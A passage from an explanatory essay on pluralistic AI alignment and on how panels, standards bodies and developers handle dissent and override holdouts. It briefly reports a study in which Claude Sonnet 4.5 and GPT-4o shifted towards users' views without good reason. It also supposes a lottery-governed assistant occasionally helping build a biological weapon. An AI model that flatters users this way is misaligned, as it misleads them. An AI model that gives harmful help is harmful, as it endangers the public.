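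Separate versions for each country have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that a local version may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. OpenAI is piloting a version for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum.

A version planned for the United Arab Emirates is a harder case. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which relays reporting by Semafor, one person involved said a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". The account is second-hand, but such a goal would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule about facts. OpenAI reportedly plans to keep offering the standard ChatGPT there as well. That would matter a great deal to Emiratis who disagree with their government,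 because a national version that protects a country from the preferences of the rest of the world doesn't protect a minority within it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer could also train one model to reflect disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways to do this:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
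- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose a user asks how to vote in the referendum. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe the main positions. A steerable model could answer as a trade unionist or a libertarian might. If 55% of the population favoured "yes", a distributionally pluralistic model would recommend "yes" in 55% of conversations.

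Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A developer could survey people, group similar answers and keep those with enough support. But a threshold of 15% would leave out camp Z's position, and a very low one could make a fringe claim look as credible as a common view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models struggled to do this.

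Overton pluralism is also not neutral on the panel's question, because an assistant that answers every request for a one-sided essay by presenting the range of views has adopted option C.

Covering many views is also different from giving a moderate answer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. There is less evidence on whether minorities recognise their own views in such answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) identified 29 papers that stated both a kind of pluralism and whose views defined success. The four on Overton pluralism all used a whole population as the standard, not a particular country or subgroup.

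Matching the overall spread of opinion can also hide errors about minorities. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split but badly misrepresents both groups.

Ordinary training seems to make models less pluralistic. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared models before and after they learned to follow instructions, and found that the instruction-trained models matched the spread of human answers less well on every task. The paper's alternative training method did better than the original models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The original models are also hard to use as they are, because they gave only about half of their probability to valid answers.

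The loss may be partly reversible. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that trained models became harder to steer mostly because they failed to recognise which answer matched a requested perspective, with refusals explaining only a small part. Extra training on recognition questions restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default behaviour mostly unchanged. A developer could therefore keep a single default and still serve users who want something else.

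Steering requires a developer to decide which perspectives to allow, and a model told to answer as a member of some group may produce a stereotype. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) worry that a model can look pluralistic on average by agreeing with a socialist in one conversation and a conservative in the next, though neither user encounters any disagreement. In small tests on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view, and seldom for good reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out conflicts of value and to change position only in response to reasons, but they acknowledge that somebody must judge which reasons are good in order to score this.

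### A proportional set of statements

A developer that wants to present several views needs a fair way to choose them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that summarises many people's opinions in a short list of statements and guarantees large enough groups a place on it.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, rules out a specific complaint. There must be no group of 20 or more who could all name the same alternative statement and give it at least a certain rating, when every one of them rates their assigned statement below that level. The process works as follows:

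1. Find the statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, making the lowest of their 20 ratings as high as possible.
2. Add it to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until there are five statements.

If the panel of 100 used this method on its four options, at least two of the five places would go to A and at least one to C. Camp Z has only ten members, so it would have no guaranteed place. On a list of ten statements, each would represent ten people, so D would have to appear.

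In practice, a language model writes the statements and predicts how people would rate them. Fish and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on abortion. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views, then generated five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

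Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". These are good results on such a divisive subject, though the matching was designed to produce high ratings.

The voting theory contributed less than these figures suggest. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three gave a rating below "well". The researchers also checked each list for groups with the complaint that the guarantee rules out, using the other list's statements as the alternatives. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' own list and nine for the simpler one, both far short of 20. The five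 would all have preferred a statement that abortion should be a crime in every case, so even the better list left out a small group with a distinct position.

The guarantee also assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-level scale. Fish and colleagues therefore suggest that participants also vote on one another's statements when the stakes are high. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a large enough group with a complaint.

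A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), lets statements differ in length. A list with one statement for a proposal and an equally long one against it would be misleading if few people held one of those views, so the paper gives more space to more common opinions.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could combine several selected answers into one response and tell the user that these are typical views. This suits a user who wants to know what people think about the referendum, but it doesn't help an assistant decide whether to write the essay. If A, C and D are all selected, the assistant has three incompatible instructions.

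### Lotteries

A lottery chooses one action but gives each camp a chance of getting its first choice. The developer picks a participant at random and adopts that person's first choice, a method voting theorists call random dictatorship. On the panel, this gives A a 55% chance, C 35% and D 10%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests that a language model before feedback training resembles a random dictatorship, because it imitates the people whose text it learned from in proportion to how much they wrote.

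With a new draw for every request, each camp's share of the decisions would be proportional to its size in the long run. This addresses the complaint of a minority that loses every vote, and it avoids the bias towards the majority that Feffer and colleagues found in averaging.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that the data normally used to train a reward model aren't enough to run such a lottery. If half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. But B is nobody's first choice in the first population, while half the people in the second rank it first. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to ask people for their favourites or record which comparisons came from the same person. Once it knows individual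 preferences, it may not need to draw names, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone as the lottery.

The lottery never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the panel example, B has no chance, although 90 people rank it second. We can use the earlier scale, which runs from 3 points for a first choice to 0 for a last, to compare the lottery with adopting B.

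| | Each member of X | Each member of Y | Each member of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (average) | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 1 |

B is better than the lottery for camp Y and just as good for the others. This result depends on the points assigned, since camp X would prefer the lottery if its members liked A much more than B. But a minority can get less from a proportional share of the decisions than from a decent compromise.

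Users could also exploit the lottery. If the assistant draws again for each request, a campaign that asks three times has a 91% chance of getting at least one essay without a note. Drawing once per user would prevent this, but the campaign could get around it by opening more accounts.

The lottery is most troubling when one outcome is dangerous. Suppose one panel member in 100 thinks an assistant should help anyone who wants to make a biological weapon. Majority rule would never allow it, but the lottery would allow it 1% of the time, and after 300 requests the assistant would have a 95% chance of having helped at least once. Giving someone with an unusual view 1% of the decisions about essays is fair because everyone else can live with the results, but 99 refusals to help make a weapon do not make up for one release of a pathogen.

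Sorensen and colleagues see the same problem in distributional pluralism, which reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. A developer could likewise hold a lottery only among options that are safe enough, but it would need another method to decide which options qualify.

### Recording dissent in the constitution

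A constitution can state a rule and also record that people disagree about it. Besides the labels "settled" and "contested", Beltoft and colleagues propose a third for matters that the drafters leave open:

| Label | When it applies | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion converges and nobody raises a material objection | One rule |
| Contested | People still disagree in good faith after discussion | A primary rule and one or more minority versions |
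| Underdetermined | The drafters deliberately leave the matter open, for example because the system will operate under conflicting laws | A limited commitment, such as obeying whichever law applies |

They expect most provisions to be settled. Hard constraints and commitments based on human rights are always settled, so a minority can't reopen them by labeling them contested.

The panel's dispute over A and C might count as contested under their tests, because it concerns values, divides whole camps and could well survive discussion. The disagreement of the camp Z member who misunderstood the law would not count, since information could change her mind.

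The requirement that a constituency share the disagreement could exclude larger groups as well as lone dissenters. Beltoft and colleagues want the disagreement to follow people's social position. In the Collective Dialogues sessions that OpenAI funded, a few people in every session objected to any restriction on what assistants may answer. If they shared only this opinion, they might not meet the requirement, however many there were.

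The primary and minority versions have the same standing in the document. The body that drafts them reviews contested provisions on a schedule. It can make a minority version primary, or mark a provision as settled once the disagreement ends.

Beltoft and colleagues leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. It could present the range of reasonable positions. It could follow the primary version by default and let particular organisations switch to a minority version. In the panel's case, the assistant might write the essay for most users but give both sides in schools. Or the model could refer the decision to a human, which Beltoft and colleagues think is often right for high-stakes uses in the public sector.

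One objection is that this only postpones the decision. When a user asks for an essay, the model must still either write it or refuse, however the provision is labelled. If the document leaves that choice to whoever trains or deploys the model, a company or government department will make it instead of a public body, and the minority may have less influence there.

This objection is serious for underdetermined provisions, and for contested ones that give the model no instructions. It is weaker when the primary version applies in the meantime. Beltoft and colleagues compare minority versions to judges' dissenting opinions, and a court with dissenters still decides the case. Camp Y would lose for now, but its alternative would already be written when the next review began. Outsiders could also see whether the same group kept losing from one version of the document to the next, which they couldn't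 if it recorded only the winning positions.

Drafters might still label every difficult question as contested. Beltoft and colleagues try to prevent this by making the proposer prove that a provision qualifies. But in their simulation, the committee recognised fewer than half of the genuine disputes when attackers flooded it with claims, so organisers would need a way to limit claims.

### Decisions that need one answer

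A safety limit protects people only if every version of the system has it. If nine versions of an assistant refuse to help with a biological weapon and one agrees, anyone who wants help will use the one that agrees. OpenAI's hard rules therefore apply to every user. They mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of priority among instructions. OpenAI's published red lines also apply to versions made for individual countries.

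Bao and colleagues suggest a similar order for individual requests. Safety, legal and privacy constraints come first. If the model then lacks information it needs to answer responsibly, it should ask, decline or refer the request to someone else. Lasting disagreements about values may then call for presenting several positions, a personalised answer or a participatory decision. In their example, a hospital employee wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak. Patients, the board and the contractor may want different things from the briefing, but privacy limits apply whichever of them the employee favours.

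Some institutions also need a single system. Conitzer and colleagues note that the US federal government may want one system for decisions that affect all its citizens, and that using two would in effect divide the country. They also warn that AI systems built for different groups may have to deal with one another and could conflict over their goals.

The panel's question combines several decisions, and only some of them need one answer. A developer can let users choose an essay's length and style, and let a school choose option C for its own pupils. But the developer needs a common rule for essays that campaigns send to the public, because the voters who read them can't choose a setting. Somebody must also decide which choices to leave to users and which need a common rule. Camp X may see the essay as a user's private writing, while camp Z sees it as an act that affects other people, and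 offering users more settings can't resolve that disagreement.

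## When may a holdout be overridden, and what are the losers owed?

Essays that campaigns send to the public need a common rule. Suppose the panel of 100 has agreed to change the assistant's default only by consensus. After a long discussion, 90 members accept option B, under which the assistant writes the essay with a note about the opposing view. The ten members of camp Z hold out because they still want it to decline. The chair can either keep the existing default or override them. Engineers, standards committees and diplomats who work by consensus have all faced this choice, and they differ on what an objector can demand before being overridden.

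### Answering an objection without satisfying it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate over the internet. It has no formal members, so it has no clear set of voters. Its working groups instead aim for rough consensus, which means they must answer every objection but can proceed even if some objectors still disagree.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that requiring unanimity would let one person stop the work by repeatedly saying no. The chair may therefore go ahead over an objection once the group has seriously considered it and has a good reason not to accommodate it. In one example, an objector prefers a more elegant protocol. The others agree that it is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code for something like the existing protocol, and an untested one might not work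 with other systems. The group need not persuade the objector, but it owes him an explanation, and he can appeal.

The number of people on each side doesn't determine whether there is rough consensus. Suppose 100 people support a protocol and a few point out that it will congest the network. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus, even if all 100 write in to say that the protocol is ready. Resnick also considers the reverse case, which he calls the most controversial. A group of about six experts has answered one member's objection, and he then recruits 100 colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to repeat it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick thinks the chair may still declare rough consensus. This protects against recruited supporters better than a head count does, because repeating an objection gives it no extra weight.

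Resnick rejects two easy ways to end a dispute: waiting until the minority is too tired to continue, and a trade in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal. Buchanan and Tullock expected such trades to make unanimity workable, but Resnick thinks they leave the problems behind both objections unsolved.

On the panel, camp Z might object that a campaign can delete the note before sending the essay. If that is right, B does little more for voters than A does, and the 35 members of camp Y, who rank A last, have reason to reconsider. Under the IETF's approach, the chair could not adopt B until somebody had addressed this objection, even with 90 members in favour.

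But camp Z might instead believe that machines should have no part in political persuasion. Resnick's approach works less well here because he is writing about engineering, where a chair can check a design against its technical requirements. He distinguishes real problems from matters of taste, and a chair could too easily treat a moral objection as taste. A panel can at most describe the objection fairly and give a reason for its decision other than the vote. Camp Z may reasonably reply that this explains the decision without answering their objection.

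Resnick's description is also partly an ideal. He complains that IETF groups often let the majority win without considering minority concerns.

### Sustained opposition and AI standards

ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, require less of a committee than Resnick does. Their directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

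The committee's leaders decide whether an objector represents an important interest. If not, they record the objection and continue. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they don't have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal. A lone objector therefore has less protection than at the IETF, where even one person's unanswered objection prevents consensus.

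National standards bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, all of them participating members, at most seven can vote against, so the draft needs at least 23 votes in favour. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count. A minority can therefore block a standard if it is large enough and gives reasons. With the same thresholds, camp Y could block a proposal on the panel, but camp Z could not.

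These rules matter for AI because a standards committee that overrules an objector affects many people who had no seat on it. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, works within a joint committee whose ISO/IEC (2024) procedures build on the same directives. EU law defines consensus in the same terms, as the standards specialist Mark Nottingham notes. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act and can adopt SC 42's where relevant, according to The European Files. Once the European Commission has assessed and published such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties, as the Commission's research service, the JRC, explains. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now published the first such standard, on quality management.

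Waiting for agreement can delay standards. The European AI standards were due in August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026, partly to ensure consensus among stakeholders. In October 2025, they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Some committee members warned that this could undermine consensus (CMS, *Speed vs Safety*, 2025), and the leaders of several standards projects asked the organisations to restore the usual process (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*).

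In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Stand-alone systems, for example, got an extra 16 months, until December 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to the missing standards. Consensus was one cause of the delay, but slides on the website of the Council of the EU also mention technical complexity and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. The people these duties would protect had to wait while the committees worked.

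The small drafting group saved time by reducing the number of people who could object, which makes it more important that outsiders can see what the group decided and why. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

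### Overruling a country

Diplomats have also overridden a holdout for violating its commitments. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, worked by consensus, so a government could veto action against itself. In January 1992, during the wars in Yugoslavia, its members agreed on an exception known as "consensus minus one". If a state committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of certain commitments, including those on human rights, the others could act without its consent, but only by taking political steps outside its territory. They suspended Yugoslavia that July.

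The exception rests on the principle that nobody should be the judge in their own case. The violator loses its veto because of its own conduct, so the other states don't have to refute its arguments. This seems a good rule for a panel on which an AI developer has seats. If the panel were deciding whether the developer had broken its own constitution, the developer's refusal should not be enough to block the decision. However, the exception removes only one state's veto, so a single loyal ally can still block action on the violator's behalf.

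At the United Nations climate talks in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia alone opposed the final agreement. Its delegate argued that the proposed emissions cuts were too small to prevent catastrophic warming. The countries had never agreed on a voting rule. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who chaired the talks, said that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto. She noted Bolivia's objection for the record and declared the agreement adopted.

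Bolivia had broken no rule, and nobody had shown that it was wrong. The UN Environment Programme had recently reported that countries' pledges fell short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C. A better reason to go ahead was that rejecting the agreement would probably not have produced larger cuts, since a few countries' objections had kept the Copenhagen talks from formally adopting an accord a year earlier. But this is a reason to prefer the agreement to none, and it doesn't address Bolivia's claim about the pledges.

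| Body | What it treats as sufficient to go ahead | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A considered answer to the objection | The working group's chair |
| ISO and IEC committees | A good-faith attempt to resolve opposition from an important interest | The committee's leaders |
| CSCE, 1992 | A serious violation by the objecting state itself | All the other states |
| Cancún, 2010 | Support from every other country, with the objection on record | The president of the talks |

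The IETF's standard demands the most of the majority, which must answer an objection regardless of how much effort it has made or how many supporters it has. It would be the best starting point for an AI panel, at least when an objection concerns facts or consequences. The CSCE's exception suits a narrower set of cases, in which the holdout is trying to avoid accountability.

### Reasons to override, and reasons not to

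The main argument for overriding a holdout is Rae's point that existing arrangements can also do harm. If the assistant's default is A, camp Z prolongs the outcome it likes least by refusing B. Its members may be hoping for a better offer, and the other 90 people could reasonably set a deadline. If the default is D, camp Z gets its first choice by refusing, so it has no incentive to compromise, and the majority can complain that ten people are deciding for everyone.

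Delay can also harm people who are not on the panel. If voters are receiving misleading essays now, another month of discussion harms them, while the panel members lose only time. An emergency can justify acting before the discussion is over, though the panel should return to the objection afterwards.

However, the holdout may be right. Suppose 99 people are each right 60% of the time about a factual question, the holdout is right 90% of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the start. If the 99 judge independently and all agree, they are almost certainly correct. But if they all rely on the same report, they count as one judge, and by the earlier method for weighting judges, the odds are 6 to 1 that the holdout is right. The vote is 99 to 1 in both cases, so the chair can tell them apart only by asking the 99 for their reasons.

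The holdout may also bear most of the harm. A member who would lose her residence permit if one side won the referendum has a stronger claim to delay the decision than one who finds the note annoying. This doesn't give her a permanent veto, because others may have a lot to lose from further delay. But before overriding her, the majority should look for a version that would harm her less, such as a stricter rule for essays about groups whose legal status is at stake.

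Overriding a holdout gives power to whoever decides that the objection has been answered. Espinosa was hosting the talks and had an obvious interest in their success. A developer's employee who chairs a panel may likewise want a result before the next product launch. The chair's power to declare consensus is safer when someone else can review its use.

An override can also make later cooperation harder. At the 2012 climate talks in Doha, the president declared decisions adopted while Russia was trying to object. In June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine insisted on discussing decision-making at the talks, and one of the main negotiating bodies lost a two-week session to the dispute. A developer that wants people to join its next panel has a similar reason not to override objectors on the current one lightly.

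### When a developer sets public input aside

A company that rejects a proposal from a public consultation is not usually overriding a holdout. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey, for example, could not block anything, because OpenAI never gave the public the decision. When OpenAI declined to allow more tailored political content despite substantial support, it was itself closer to a holdout, because its refusal alone stopped the change, although unlike camp Z it could not be overridden.

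The company therefore has to justify keeping a veto, as well as each use of it. Using the veto would break the company's word if it had promised to follow the result, but not if it had promised only to listen. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron of France said he would pass on a citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter". The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government later weakened others. At their final session, the members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

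Whether a veto is justified also depends on its grounds. A developer has the least choice when the grounds are legal, but only where the law applies. A ban on automated political messages in one country does not justify refusing requests for them everywhere. The developer should name the law so that others can check whether it requires the refusal.

Safety is a strong ground for overriding participants when the danger falls on people who weren't consulted. Participants can accept a risk for themselves, but their approval doesn't entitle them to impose it on others, such as voters. By the same argument, a developer has less freedom to refuse stricter limits. If a panel asked for such limits on persuasive essays and the company refused because customers would dislike them, it would be imposing a risk on the public that the panel had rejected. Too much caution can also harm people, for instance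 by withholding medical information, so a developer needs evidence of the risk either way. Without evidence, outsiders can't tell a safety concern from a wish to avoid bad publicity.

Some of OpenAI's reasons concerned the limits of a survey of individual answers. OpenAI notes that participants might have approved of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. That is also a good reason to raise these issues with participants and ask them again, since they might change their minds or have an answer to the concerns. OpenAI acknowledges that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

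A proposal rejected as infeasible may become feasible as models improve. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and a later model might do this better. A developer that rejects a proposal as infeasible should say what would have to improve before it reconsiders.

Overrides are hardest to justify when the disagreement is one of principle. If the participants know the facts, face no legal obstacle and endanger nobody else, the company is preferring its own values to theirs. It may have the legal right to do that with its own product, but it has no better claim than camp Z to speak for the public, so it should present the rule as its own choice.

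### Do fair procedures make losers accept a decision?

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who wanted a different result to accept a decision as fair. Elections depend on this consent because a defeated party must hand over power or remain out of office. A developer might hope to earn the same acceptance by explaining its decisions well.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of doing this with 181 American crowdworkers, who voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritising domestic applicants. The researchers then told every participant that each decision had gone against them.

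The experiment varied whether participants were interviewed and whether they used a visualisation, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. About half of the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. About half, some of whom had been interviewed, used the visualisation before seeing each decision. It charted other interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants explored three profiles, with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices.

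The table shows how the visualisation affected people who had not had the interview. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
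| Support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |
| Certainty about their own position | −0.13 | −0.33 to 0.07 |

An effect of 0.71 is fairly large. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who used the visualisation trusted the process more than about 76% of those who did not. Participants also reported more respect for others and thought them more rational. But they did not become significantly more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and they did not change their minds about the policies. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was about half as large as the effect on trust, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

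The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. It also seems to have reduced the benefit of the visualisation. Among people who were interviewed, the visualisation's estimated effect on trust was only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. If so, a developer that asks for a lot of people's time should expect them to want more than an explanation when it rejects their views.

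The comparison favours the visualisation, because people who didn't see it got little more than the result and a brief statement about the majority. A good written explanation might have helped them too. The experiment did not separate the effects of hearing people's voices, reading life stories and seeing the distribution of opinion. Participants also had nothing at stake, since the decisions were simulated.

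Because everyone lost, the experiment cannot show how much winning would have raised people's trust in the process. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used many experiments to address that question in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They found that fair procedures matter, but that a favourable outcome is by far the strongest influence on whether people accept a decision. They concluded that governments can gain little acceptance through the procedures available to them.

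The two findings are compatible because Fulay and colleagues kept the outcome the same and found that a better process raised losers' trust, while Esaiasson and colleagues compared the influence of process and outcome. One person Fulay and colleagues interviewed would think "they must have listened" after winning a vote, but would not feel heard after losing one. A developer can expect a good procedure to soften a loss but not make up for it, and camp Z may never accept B.

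### Acceptance does not prove legitimacy

The experiment also shows why a developer should not treat acceptance as proof that its process was fair. To make the losses believable, the researchers showed supporters of the $30 minimum wage profiles of real people who mostly opposed it, and showed opponents profiles of people who mostly supported it. Participants who saw these profiles trusted the process more, even though the researchers had created the majority by choosing which profiles to show.

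One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording reassured them. Another, who had not seen the visualisation, called the process "rigged". The first participant's suspicion was closer to the truth. The staging was a reasonable research method, but a company could use the same technique to make its own preference look like the public's.

People may also accept a decision because they are tired, defer to experts or see no way to change it. Rejection is no better as evidence, since someone may reject a fair result simply because she lost. A developer can therefore survey the losers to learn whether they trust the process, but someone has to examine how the process worked to learn whether it deserves their trust.

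### What dissenters are owed

A fair process cannot promise people that they will win, or that they will feel satisfied when they lose. It can give them five things:

- **A hearing before the decision.** The objector may know something the others have missed, and nobody can use that knowledge after the decision is final.
- **Published reasons.** An objector can challenge a mistaken fact or a weak argument only if she knows what the decision relied on.
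- **A record of the objection.** Without one, people who read the result later will think that agreement was wider than it was.
- **A date for review.** The evidence, the technology and people's opinions can all change.
- **A route of appeal or exit.** The people who made a decision are poorly placed to judge their own mistakes, and someone who can leave does not have to live with those mistakes.

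A hearing is worth little if it cannot affect the result. Beltoft and colleagues call this danger "participation washing" and admit that it is hard to prevent by design. One partial test is whether an organiser can point to proposals that changed because of an objection. But the chair can move on if a holdout only repeats an argument that the group has already answered.

The reasons for an override should address the objection itself. One participant in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues complained that "the majority supported this" was not a reason. That complaint is fair if the group promised to decide by consensus, but too strong for a vote under equal terms, where having more votes is a reason to adopt an option. To override camp Z, the panel would have to explain why B is acceptable even though campaigns can delete the note. If a developer needs to keep some details of a safety risk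 secret, it could publish the general concern and show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

Recording a dissent takes almost no effort, and a constitution with contested provisions can include the minority's wording and note that it lost. Reviews take more effort, so a developer could tie them to the reason for the decision. If it rejected a proposal because models couldn't infer intent, it should reconsider the proposal when a new model can. A fixed review date is still useful as a backstop, because the developer might otherwise never decide that conditions have changed.

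Someone other than the original decision-maker needs to hear appeals. Meta set up an Oversight Board that can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. The board's policy recommendations aren't binding, but Meta has to respond to them publicly. An AI developer could give a similar body the power to send a decision back when the developer's staff have ignored an objection or relied on a false claim. The body would not need to write the rule itself, and giving it that power would only move the veto from one small group to another.

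Some dissenters need more of this than others. A member of camp Y who loses an ordinary majority vote has had an equal say and can't expect a personal reply. The holdouts in camp Z are owed a direct answer because the panel told them it would not act without consensus. People who can't opt out have the strongest claim to an appeal. A voter who receives a campaign's essays may never have heard of the panel, and the developer should let her challenge the rule even though she took no part in making it.
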